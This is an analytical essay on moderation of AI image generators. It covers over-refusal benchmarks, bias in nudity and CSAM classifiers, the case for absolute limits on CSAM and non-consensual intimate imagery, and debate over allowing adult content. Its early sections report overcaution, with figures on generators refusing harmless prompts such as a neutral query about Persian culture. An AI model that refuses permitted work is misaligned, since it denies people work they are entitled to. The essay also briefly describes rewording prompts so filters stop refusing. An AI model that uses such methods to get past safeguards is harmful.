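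| Generator | Harmless refused, all | Harmful handled safely, all | Harmless refused, sexual | Harmful handled safely, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% | 34.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 100.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |

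Safer generators generally refused more harmless prompts (a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would be a perfect match), but some checks were better than others. On sexual prompts, DALL·E 3's programming interface handled 99.5% of harmful requests safely and refused half as many harmless ones as Imagen 3, which was hardly any safer.

A more recent example is the CSAM classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026. After testing it on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A better classifier can therefore reduce false alarms without protecting children less.

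OVERT also suggests that only some generators treat sexual content more strictly than other subjects, a question OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 could not settle. Imagen 3 refused more harmless prompts about sex than about anything else, but FLUX refused 86.5% of harmless prompts about violence, and DALL·E 3's API was strictest about illegal activities.

Some refusals made little sense. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair of prompts, a generator rejected a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling but accepted a realistic picture of smugglers studying a map. Cheng and colleagues think this may be a serious flaw in the filters. Another explanation is that the benchmark's labels are debatable, since the picture labeled harmful could be a still from a crime film.

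The percentages do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause refusals. They also ran FLUX at its lowest tolerance for risky content, and companies have since released newer generators.

Over-refusal remains a problem in some newer products. In tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which studies stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 rejected one neutral prompt, about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people, three times. Some of the missing images may not have been safety refusals, because the prompts were often abstract and the model sometimes replied with text.

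### Are nudity filters fair?

An average error rate can hide large differences between subjects. Artists can easily lose out, because the human body is a common subject in art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) compared three nudity classifiers on several collections of images. One classifier wrongly flagged fewer artworks than the others, but the researchers concluded that it was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at distinguishing art from pornography. A museum that chose it because it raised few false alarms might also let more pornography through.

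Women may also lose access to useful pictures. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* found that moderation affected women's health topics, and argues that this could make it harder for women to discuss their health and seek care. For example, a filter may confuse a picture of a breast examination with sexual content because both show breasts.

In a forum post, *API Issue*, a user of OpenAI's API complained that an output check had labelled a picture of two women in leotards leading an aerobics class "sexual" and blocked it. The user said ChatGPT accepted such requests. One complaint can't show bias against women, particularly as the prompt also described the two women as attractive and petite. A fair test would send the same prompt many times with women and with men and compare how often the check blocks each.

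The same method could reveal bias against LGBTQ people. OVERT sorts its prompts by topic, not by who appears in the picture, so it can't show whether a filter treats two men kissing as more sexual than a man and a woman kissing. A developer could test this with just a few hundred pairs of prompts that are identical except for the couple's genders.

Bias can also leave some victims with less protection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI's new CSAM classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as Black at 2.5 to 4 times the rate of the others.

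Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures and expect it to investigate the cause. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish comparable results, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs are fairer. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but also flag more innocent ones, so improving the training data is probably better.

### When to refuse, ask or draw something else

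Besides blocking or allowing a request, a system can ask for clarification or offer a milder edit. It should refuse when the harmful part of the request is its main purpose, as when a user asks it to undress a classmate in a photo. No clarification could make that edit acceptable, and a milder edit of the same photo might still help someone harass her. The refusal only needs to explain briefly that the service doesn't sexualise real people. Telling the user exactly which word or detail triggered the block would help a persistent abuser more than an honest user.

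Asking the user a question makes sense when the answer would change what the system draws. If someone wants "a diagram for a breast clinic", the system can ask whether to show self-examination or the stages of surgery. Asking "Do you have this person's consent?" is much less useful, because a dishonest user will say yes.

A safer version of a requested image works well when it still serves the user's likely purpose. For example, a battlefield without gore may be enough for a history teacher. OpenAI relies heavily on this approach for Images 2.5, but doesn't report how many of the safe pictures in its tests would have satisfied the user.

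Rewording a request can easily change what it asks for. Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword harmless prompts to make refusals less likely, then checked by hand whether the meaning had stayed the same. It had for 66.2% of the prompts about sexual content and only 44.0% of those about illegal activities. A surgeon who asks for a diagram of mastectomy scars and receives a picture of a clothed woman has effectively been refused, so the system should show users what it changed and let them correct any misunderstanding.

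For the most serious requests, a provider can do more than refuse. ChatGPT now responds to attempts to find child abuse material with a warning about the consequences and directions to specialist help, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, but keeps the specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. This graduated response gives people worried about their own behaviour a chance to seek help, but it makes accuracy especially important, because an innocent user flagged by mistake loses a day's access as well as a picture.

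## Why are sexual images of children and of unconsenting people treated as absolute limits?

For most subjects, a provider decides how strict to be by comparing the harm a check prevents with the harmless pictures it blocks. Many providers skip that comparison for CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and prohibit both outright. The two prohibitions need separate arguments because NCII always shows an identifiable person who did not agree to it, while some AI-generated CSAM shows a child who does not exist, though it often shows an identifiable child too.

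### What a fake nude does to the person in it

A fake nude of a colleague can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. Someone has used her likeness for sexual entertainment without asking her, and she has to keep working with people who have seen the image.

Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen were victims of sexual deepfakes, eleven of them women. The other ten had made or shared such images or threatened to, and eight of them were men. Victims described anxiety, depression and shame, and some said the abuse had damaged their family relationships or their work. A threat alone could cause lasting anxiety and affect everyday decisions, which gave the person making it a form of control. Victims also worried about who would think the pictures were real, and had to prove that they weren't.

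A sample of 25 can reveal kinds of harm but not how common they are, and people who were barely upset by a fake nude may have been less likely to volunteer. The perpetrators' accounts suggest that easy tools and a feeling of anonymity lowered the barriers to abuse, and a provider can change both.

The harm is hard to undo because images are easy to copy. A website can delete an image, but anyone who saved it can post it again years later.

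Most victims are women. Flynn and colleagues cite media and cybersecurity reports estimating that 96–98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99% of the people in them are women. The targets were mostly celebrities at first, but Kamachee and colleagues point out that almost anyone could be targeted once a few ordinary photos were enough to make a deepfake.

### How many people have experienced it?

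Survey results vary widely. Flynn and colleagues report that between 1.8% and 14.1% of adults said they had been victims, depending on the study. In a Thorn survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, the figure was 6%, close to the 1 in 17 mentioned earlier, which may come from the same research. But Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found that 36.3% of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had made an AI nude of them without their consent.

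There are good reasons to doubt the highest figure. Only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw Steel's consent form let their child take part, and families who had already encountered the problem may have been more willing to agree. Of the 936 children who began the survey, 264 gave an age outside the 13–17 range, even though the survey company had recruited them through their parents as teenagers, which raises doubts about who was answering. Of the final sample, 55% said they had used a nudifier on a picture of themselves, a far higher rate than earlier studies found for ordinary sexting.

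Thorn's 6% is more plausible. It would mean about 60 victims in a school of 1,000 pupils, and surveys miss victims who never found out about the images. The evidence on adults is weaker still. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, found that many studies count deepfakes together with real intimate photos shared without consent.

### How AI-generated CSAM harms real children

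Offenders use AI to make new images of children who appear in existing photographs of abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a woman in her twenties who was abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained adapters on the pictures and share these adapters for free, so other people can generate scenes that never happened.

In a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen images of their abuse would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates AI image generators, so it measures the effect of circulating photographs. New images of the same people probably add to the harm, but Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) acknowledge in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that it isn't yet clear whether victims of AI-generated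 images suffer distinct kinds of trauma.

Other victims had no earlier abuse images in circulation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, knows of more than 275 identified victims from 2024 and 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

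AI also makes sexual extortion easier, because a blackmailer no longer needs an intimate picture from the child. NCMEC has seen offenders fake one after a child refused to send a nude. Kale and colleagues cite a US survey in which 13% of sexual extortion victims said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material. In an Australian survey, 41% of young victims said someone had digitally manipulated the material, a broader category that includes ordinary photo editing.

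NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* mentions at least three dozen American teenage boys who killed themselves after blackmailers demanded money, though it does not say how many cases involved AI. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* reports that 95% of the sextortion cases in its British figures involved boys, whereas girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images for which the charity recorded the child's sex in 2025.

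Some of the abusers are children themselves. In 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 200 schools and universities in South Korea, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers, according to IWF. In Britain, under-18s can ask a confidential service to remove sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 requests in the first half of 2026 in which the child thought at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 requests involved illegal material, but they relied on the child's judgement about whether images were fake. The service only began asking children about this in 2025, so part of the increase may come from more children answering the question.

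Artificial images can also harm children who don't appear in them. A photograph of abuse may be the only sign that a child needs rescuing, and investigators lose time if they first have to work out whether the child exists. IWF says its analysts can often identify an artificial image only because they recognise the victim and know that the scene never took place. NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files labelled only about 11,000. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that the extra work delays help for children, but they don't estimate how many cases it has affected.

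### What do the 440,000 reports count?

The best-known statistic about AI-generated CSAM, 440,000 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, is misleading. Kale and colleagues describe these as reports of AI-generated material, but NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025), which published the figure, called them reports of generative AI "related to" child sexual exploitation, a much broader category. The comparison figure of 7,000, given for "2023 and 2024", covers only the first half of 2024. NCMEC received 4,700 such reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

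Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was scanning data it planned to use for training AI models. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains the confusion in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for training data, uploads and newly generated pictures. A press count for the same six months gave 485,000 reports, of which Amazon had submitted 380,000. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. They were apparent matches with known images of real victims, and many were false alarms because Amazon had set its scan so broadly. At least 78% of the 485,000 reports therefore did not involve AI-generated CSAM.

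NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in all of 2025. The categories add up to slightly less than that total because of rounding or missing classifications.

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, other companies | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
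| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

NCMEC also gives a total of 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000, so about 80% of the reports concern people who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. Doing so is serious, but these reports don't establish that the tool produced a new image.

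The true amount of AI-generated CSAM could be higher or lower than these numbers suggest. One report may cover many images, and nobody reports what an offender makes on a private computer with an open-weight model.

The Internet Watch Foundation's figures are better evidence of growth because its analysts assess the images themselves. They found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. They put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they also found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

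AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles. Its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports containing such material in 2025, while Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds. Fewer than 1 in 600 reports therefore contained AI-generated material, although a single report can contain many images.

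### Could artificial images replace real abuse?

An absolute limit is hardest to justify for a sexual picture of an imaginary child that its maker never shows to anyone. The philosophers Moen and Sterri discussed such material in 2018, before today's generators existed. According to a summary by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the two philosophers argued that material involving no real child may not be harmful in itself and might give some people an alternative to abusing a child.

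The argument that AI-generated images could give people who are attracted to children a safer outlet deserves a serious answer. People do not choose this attraction, and an outlet that prevented even a few assaults would be valuable. There is also some evidence for the argument in population studies, including one by Diamond and colleagues in 2011, which have linked easier access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offences. But these studies compare rates as access changes, and other things that affect crime may change at the same time.

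The evidence that viewing CSAM leads to abuse also has weaknesses. IWF cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 CSAM users on the dark web, in which 44% said that viewing the material had made them think about seeking contact with a child and 37% said they had sought it. The respondents were anonymous volunteers, and without a comparison group the survey can't show whether they would have sought contact anyway. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also cite a study in which people who used CSAM more often, or used more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact, but those people may already have had a stronger interest in abusing children. Both studies concern CSAM in general, so neither isolates the effect of artificial images.

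Access to artificial images could stop some people with a sexual interest in children from abusing a child and lead others to do so. The overall effect on abuse depends on the size of each group, and none of these studies measures both. IWF is therefore right that nobody has shown artificial CSAM to be an effective form of harm reduction, but its claim that the material increases the risk of contact offending goes further than the evidence.

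The practical objections are stronger. Ó Ciardha and colleagues compare the idea with programmes that give drug users measured doses under supervision. An image generator, by contrast, supplies unlimited material in private, tailored to the user's wishes and as extreme as he likes. He can share it in forums where others encourage him, or with people who have never viewed CSAM. It is also hard to guarantee that an image is wholly synthetic, since some popular models learned from data that included real abuse images. Once an image circulates, investigators may have to search for the child in it. A general-purpose service can't prevent any of this after the user has the file.

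Ó Ciardha and colleagues, one of whom works for the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, do not rule out research into whether some carefully controlled material could help particular people avoid offending. The material could not depict real children or be made from images of them. Such a study would need clinicians, legal permission and ethical review, and the possibility of one gives an ordinary image service no reason to allow CSAM in the meantime.

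### Why ordinary weighing doesn't settle the matter

When a provider decides whether to allow images of gory battlefields, it can reasonably weigh their value to teachers and film-makers against the distress to some viewers. With non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), the user gets all the benefit, while the person harmed did not consent and isn't part of the conversation. A man's enjoyment of a fake nude of his colleague does not offset any of the harm to her, however much he wants the picture.

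An adult's consent can make a sexual image of them acceptable, but a child cannot give valid consent, so child sexual abuse material (CSAM) can never become acceptable in this way.

Prohibiting these images also prevents very little legitimate work. It is hard to think of a lesson, film or medical textbook that needs a sexual image of a real child or an unwilling adult. The main exception is safety testing, and Britain is giving authorised bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) a legal way to test whether models can produce such images. The biggest drawback is that imperfect checks block lawful pictures by mistake.

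Someone who favours weighing every case could reply that this is still weighing, with a very large harm on one side and a very small benefit on the other. The two approaches usually agree, but they can differ when a user promises that the victim will never find out. If only experienced harm counts, a picture that stays secret does almost no harm. Many people would say that the user has still wronged her, because he has no right to use her this way. A provider does not have to resolve that disagreement, because it cannot know whether the picture will stay secret.

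The same uncertainty explains why a provider should refuse to make NCII, as it does CSAM, whether or not the user would share it. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) puts sexual images of children in a category of their own because society regards making them as harmful, even if nobody distributes them. Many laws on sexual images of adults have focused on sharing, although South Korea now also punishes possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes. But a provider has to act when the image is made, because if it waits to see whether the user shares a fake nude, it can no longer prevent the harm.

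A fixed rule also protects victims from biased judgements about how much they suffer. Flynn and colleagues describe a study in Australia, Britain and the United States in which people thought sexual deepfakes harmed male victims less than female ones, and Black women less than white or Asian women. A reviewer who weighed each request separately might share these biases and give some victims less protection.

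### Cases near the line

A sexual cartoon of an imaginary child does not re-victimise anyone, and it is unlikely to mislead an investigator or help a blackmailer. The main remaining argument against it is that it may encourage abuse, and this argument has the least evidence behind it. A developer can still reasonably prohibit sexual cartoons of children, because the loss to lawful users is small, but the case is weaker than for realistic images. If the cartoon depicts a real child, the arguments about identifiable victims also apply. None of this requires banning the subject of abuse, since a graphic novel can tell a survivor's story without sexualising the child.

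Adults who look young pose a different problem. An imaginary person has no actual age, so a provider can only judge how old the figure looks. A real adult could prove her age with an identity document, but a general-purpose service rarely has a way to check that the document belongs to the person in the photo. Refusing sexual images in doubtful cases is sensible, though it excludes some adults who have done nothing wrong.

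Satire is the strongest example of a legitimate use that a strict rule against non-consensual intimate imagery can block. Cartoonists have long drawn powerful people naked to mock their vanity, and requiring a politician's consent would defeat the purpose. A crude caricature of a naked president makes a political point without giving viewers a convincing sexual image of him. A photorealistic sex scene does give them such an image, and it humiliates him even if it is labelled satire. A provider could allow the caricature and refuse the sex scene, but reasonable people will disagree about some pictures in between.

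Teenagers sometimes make sexual images of themselves. These images can still be CSAM, and a blackmailer or classmate can still misuse them. A service should refuse a teenager's request to make one, but treat the teenager as someone who may need help. Steel notes that American prosecutors often prefer education to criminal charges when teenagers make such images consensually.

Finally, an adult may ask for a nude based on her own photo. If she is telling the truth, the picture is not nonconsensual intimate imagery, but someone who had stolen her photo could make the same request. A live identity check could show that the user is the person in the photo, but not whether a partner is pressuring her. A service without such a check has to refuse both her and the impostor. She loses a picture she was entitled to make, but that loss is much smaller than the harm to a woman whose photo an impostor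 uses.

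## Should developers also restrict lawful adult sexual content?

Lawful adult content, such as an erotic drawing of an imaginary couple, doesn't show a child or anyone who refused consent, so the reasons for an absolute limit don't apply. Providers have to weigh its benefits against its risks, as they do for violence or satire. Most large providers still prohibit pornographic images. They have some good reasons, but several of the usual arguments support an age check or a bar on real people's likenesses better than a general ban.

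### What the main providers allow

The table shows the restrictions that six companies have announced.

| Company | What it restricts | Where the restriction applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Erotic images, except in artistic, scientific, historical or similar contexts | Training data, prompts, uploads and finished images |
| Google | Pornographic and erotic images, with allowance for educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses | Requests, finished images and distribution |
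| Stability AI | Images "not suitable for work" | Training data, prompts and uploads |
| Runway | Sexual images of adults | Training data |
| xAI | Sexual images of real people, but not topless images of imaginary adults | Requests and finished images |
| CivitAI | Models that recreate real people, but not other sexual models | Files that users share on the site |

OpenAI has separate rules for its users and its models. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid users to make non-consensual intimate content, sexualise anyone under 18 or expose minors to sexual content, but contain no general ban on adult material. The wider restriction is in the *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Under it, models should not produce erotica in text, sound or pictures unless the context makes it appropriate.

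OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in practice. The company's tests of Images 2.5 still counted sexual content as a violation.

OpenAI lists CSAM among its red lines for every deployment, but it can vary its rule on erotica by product or by the user's age. In a letter to two US senators, Park (2024), a policy head at OpenAI, wrote that the company removes sexually explicit material from its training data and tries to block all adult images, not only NCII.

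Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars users from generating or distributing content made for pornography or sexual gratification. For its Gemini chatbot, Google also considers whether a picture has an educational or artistic purpose. An anatomy lesson may therefore be acceptable, while erotica with no such purpose is not.

Stability AI filters sexual material even though it requires users to be at least 18, so children's access can't be its only concern. Runway keeps sexual images of adults out of its training data as a child-safety measure. xAI is the most permissive large developer, and TechSpot describes its chatbot Grok as famous for a "Spicy" mode. CivitAI bans models of real people but still hosts large amounts of sexual material.

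### Why OpenAI shelved its adult mode

When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, it said it was exploring whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings. Joanne Jang, who worked on the document, suggested this might include lawful, non-abusive images and videos, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024).

In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content and presented the change as a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). An example in its Model Spec shows how limited the change was. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the 2024 version recommended a flat refusal, while the October 2025 version recommends a suggestive story without explicit detail.

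That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he answered objections by saying the company was not the "moral police of the world" and comparing the plan to age limits on films. OpenAI delayed the launch twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026).

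The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several problems:

- When engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.
- The software that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.
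- Advisers feared that sexual conversations would create unhealthy emotional attachments.
- Some investors thought the likely income too small to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

These problems don't all apply to image generators. The adult mode was mainly for conversations, and Altman had said that it would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. Users could plausibly become attached to a chatbot that plays a lover for months, but they are much less likely to become attached to a tool that draws nudes. The difficulties with training and age estimates would be at least as serious for images. The investors' objection depends on the company, and a small firm with no business customers to lose might reach the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's decision is therefore good evidence that adult content was a bad choice for OpenAI, but weaker evidence that nobody can offer it responsibly.

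### Do the arguments for restriction hold up?

The best argument for restriction based on the model itself is that a model that can generate explicit images is easier to use for abuse. The experiments on concept fusion support this. The illegal scenarios that OpenAI's engineers encountered also suggest that training on sexual data can give a model unwanted abilities, although those models produced text.

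A ban on adult sexual content also makes a model easier to test. Developers generally may not prompt a model for CSAM to test whether it can produce it, so Stability AI uses prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity instead. If a model can't generate a naked adult, it probably can't generate a naked child either. Stability AI tested all its models this way in the year to April 2025 and reported no problems related to CSAM. A developer that allows adult nudity can't use this test, because its model is meant to generate naked adults, and doing so doesn't show whether it can also generate naked children.

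Another argument for restriction is that a filter can't determine a person's age or whether they consented. The lack of proof of consent is a strong reason to refuse sexual edits of uploaded photos, but a much weaker reason to refuse sexual content about an invented adult described in words. Age is a harder problem, because allowing adult content removes one of the two checks that protect children.

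Suppose that users make 1,000 requests for sexual images of childlike figures. Under a general ban, a picture reaches the user only if it escapes both the check for sexual content and the check for apparent age. If these catch 96% and 97% of such pictures and fail independently, the number that get through is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.03 \approx 1$$

On a service that allows adult content, only the age check remains, and 30 get through. The age check would need a recall of about 99.9% to match the ban.

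The two rates are roughly what OpenAI reported for Sora 2's sexual-content checks and for the GPT-4o classifier that recognises children in uploaded photos, so they come from different products and tests. Real failures would also overlap, which would narrow the gap. But it is large enough that a provider shouldn't switch off its nudity check and rely on its existing age check alone. A stricter age check would also fail to recognise more adults, and the GPT-4o classifier already failed to recognise many.

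People also argue that mistakes about sexual images do more harm than other mistakes. This is true when the image shows a real person, and that harm justifies a very low threshold for blocking. A request to undress someone in an uploaded photo easily exceeds that threshold, but a request for a sexual image of an imaginary middle-aged couple probably doesn't. If a filter meant to block images of imaginary adults misses one, hardly anyone is harmed.

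The provider's own losses can be larger than the direct harm. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok's production of CSAM and non-consensual images had alarmed OpenAI's investors. A company can reasonably protect its reputation, but damage to that reputation is a poor measure of how much an image harms people.

Intermediaries also put commercial pressure on developers to restrict sexual content. Payment companies helped push CivitAI into banning models of real people. Google's publisher policy *Sexually explicit content* prohibits websites from carrying graphic sexual material, including pornographic cartoons, or promoting services that make deepfake pornography. App stores have similar power because a company loses many phone users if a store rejects its app.

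These demands can make a ban commercially necessary without making it right. Payment firms prevent serious harm when they refuse to serve nudifiers, but refusing all erotic art mostly restricts lawful expression. A provider might be able to satisfy an app store by offering adult images only on a separate website, but it can't avoid payment firms so easily.

The last argument is that performers in the training data didn't consent to this use. Someone who agreed to appear in a pornographic film years ago did not agree to let the footage train a model that might replace her, and certainly not to appear in new scenes. This is a good reason to license training data and block performers' likenesses, but not to ban the content itself, because a developer could pay willing performers. Illustrators make much the same complaint about image generators, and few people conclude that generators should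 be blocked from producing illustrations.

### How well do age checks work?

To prevent children from using a generator for pornography, a provider has to know which users are children. Asking users to declare their age, as Stability AI's terms do, stops only children who answer truthfully. A provider can also estimate age from how someone uses the service, or ask for an identity document.

OpenAI's reported error rate of 10% is hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish children mistaken for adults from adults mistaken for children. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and misjudges 10% of each group. It would give 10,000 minors access to adult content and deny it to 90,000 adults.

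Under OpenAI's original plan, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*, only verified adults would get erotica, and anyone whose age was uncertain would get the version for under-18s. This protects more children but restricts more adults. Those adults could prove their age with a document, but some would reasonably refuse because that might create a record linking their identity to an interest in sexual images.

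Identifying teenagers protects them only if the restrictions applied to them work. In August 2026 OpenAI began trying to enrol all young users automatically in a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). By October the nonprofit Common Sense Media had tested this version and found that its safeguards didn't work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). If age estimation identified 90% of teenagers and the teen filter then blocked 90% of their attempts to make sexual images, 19% of all teenagers' attempts would still succeed.

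How much a teenager's access matters depends on what the tool can do. Ordinary pornography is easy to find elsewhere, so a tool that makes sexual images only of imaginary adults adds fairly little risk, but one that can make fake nudes of a classmate adds a great deal. Reliably blocking real people's likenesses therefore prevents more harm to teenagers than modestly improving age estimates, and unlike an age check, it also restrains adults.

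### The case for creative freedom

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang (2025) made the fullest public case for permissive rules from inside a large developer. She led OpenAI's work on model behaviour and was writing the week the company added GPT-4o's image generator to ChatGPT, in March 2025. She explained why OpenAI was replacing blanket refusals on sensitive subjects with narrower rules against real-world harm.

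She starts from the view that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what everyone else may create, because users find good uses that the employees never imagined. She also objects to requiring people to justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. She argues that broad restrictions feel safe to the people who write them, partly because nobody sees the jokes, ideas and pictures that the restrictions prevent.

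Jang's examples show how caution can be insulting. An earlier model refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these features were offensive. A filter that treats every naked body as dangerous has a similar effect.

Her argument works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the user. OpenAI chose to let public figures opt out of being depicted. That may be tolerable for political cartoons, but it would be a bad rule for sexual images, because most victims would not think to opt out before someone abused their photo. The following winter, Grok produced such images on a mass scale.

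Jang did not defend those uses. Reason reports that when an interviewer asked her about porn in 2024, she said the answer depended on how porn was defined and ruled out deepfakes. In her 2025 essay, she also supports stronger protection for under-18s. She doesn't discuss pornography there, but her reasoning fits a service that allows sexual images of imaginary adults and keeps strict rules about children and real people.

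The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that competition and politics also influenced OpenAI, since Grok had almost no restrictions on images at the time and American opinion was turning against content moderation. That may well be true, but it doesn't weaken Jang's arguments.

Altman appeals to adult autonomy. Adults may lawfully read erotic novels and draw nudes, and it is hard to see why using a generator should change that. One reply is that the provider makes the picture, so it can decline, just as an illustrator can turn down an erotic commission without violating anyone's freedom.

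That reply holds only if the customer can choose another illustrator. If a few companies supply nearly all good generators, their shared preferences can have much the same effect as a law, but without a legislature or a court. The concern is greater for payment networks, because one refusal can affect every generator that relies on them. For now, open-weight models and smaller services give adults alternatives to the large providers.

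Art, education and sexual health are better arguments for exceptions than for allowing pornography, and OpenAI's and Google's written policies already include such exceptions. The Model Spec counts refusing a factual question about intercourse as a mistake. Making the exceptions work in practice is harder and depends partly on where the developer applies the restriction. A check on finished images can, in principle, allow a breastfeeding guide and block pornography. Filtering all nudity out of the training data makes the model worse at producing both, and the developer cannot then make an exception for an artist or doctor.

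A general ban on lawful sexual content could both harm and help sex workers. It would prevent a performer from generating promotional pictures of herself, but without a ban she may lose customers to generated pornography, perhaps including pictures of women who look like her. LGBTQ adults may benefit more than most from being able to make erotic images if commercial pornography rarely shows people like them. A ban may also harm them more if nudity filters wrongly block images of same-sex couples, though that needs to be measured.

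### Would a ban push users to worse services?

If careful companies refuse all adult content, people who want it may go to careless ones. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, made this argument in a 2024 NPR story carried by LAist. She said it was better for OpenAI to offer "legal porn with safety in mind" than for people to get it from open models without safeguards. In the same story, the law professor Tiffany Li warned that bad actors would quickly exploit any tool that made pornographic images or videos.

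They may both be right, because they are talking about different users. Someone who wants pictures of imaginary adults might prefer a reputable service, which could keep that person's money and attention away from sites that also sell fake nudes. But a reputable service will refuse to make a fake nude of a colleague, so someone who wants one will either try to get around its checks or go elsewhere. Allowing adult content therefore does little to draw abusers away from careless services, and it gives them another service to try to misuse.

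The history of Stable Diffusion is good evidence that displacement happens, since most people on CivitAI who wanted sexual images apparently stayed with version 1. The futurist Tracey Follows, interviewed by Axios, expects smaller and more entrepreneurial firms to fill the gap that large companies leave. Whether displacement increases abuse is harder to establish, because that would require comparing how much NCII and CSAM people make when a careful adult service exists and when none does.

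### Measures short of a ban

A provider that wants to allow adult images can choose narrower measures, each of which addresses only part of the risk.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | Main risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Age check on users | Children using the service for pornography | Adults making CSAM or NCII |
| No uploaded photos or named people | Fake nudes of real people | Sexual images of childlike imaginary figures |
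| Opt-in setting | Adults seeing sexual images they did not want | Deliberate misuse |
| Separate model trained without children | Combining children with sexual content | Fake nudes of adults |
| General ban | All of the above, as far as the checks work | Users moving to less careful services |

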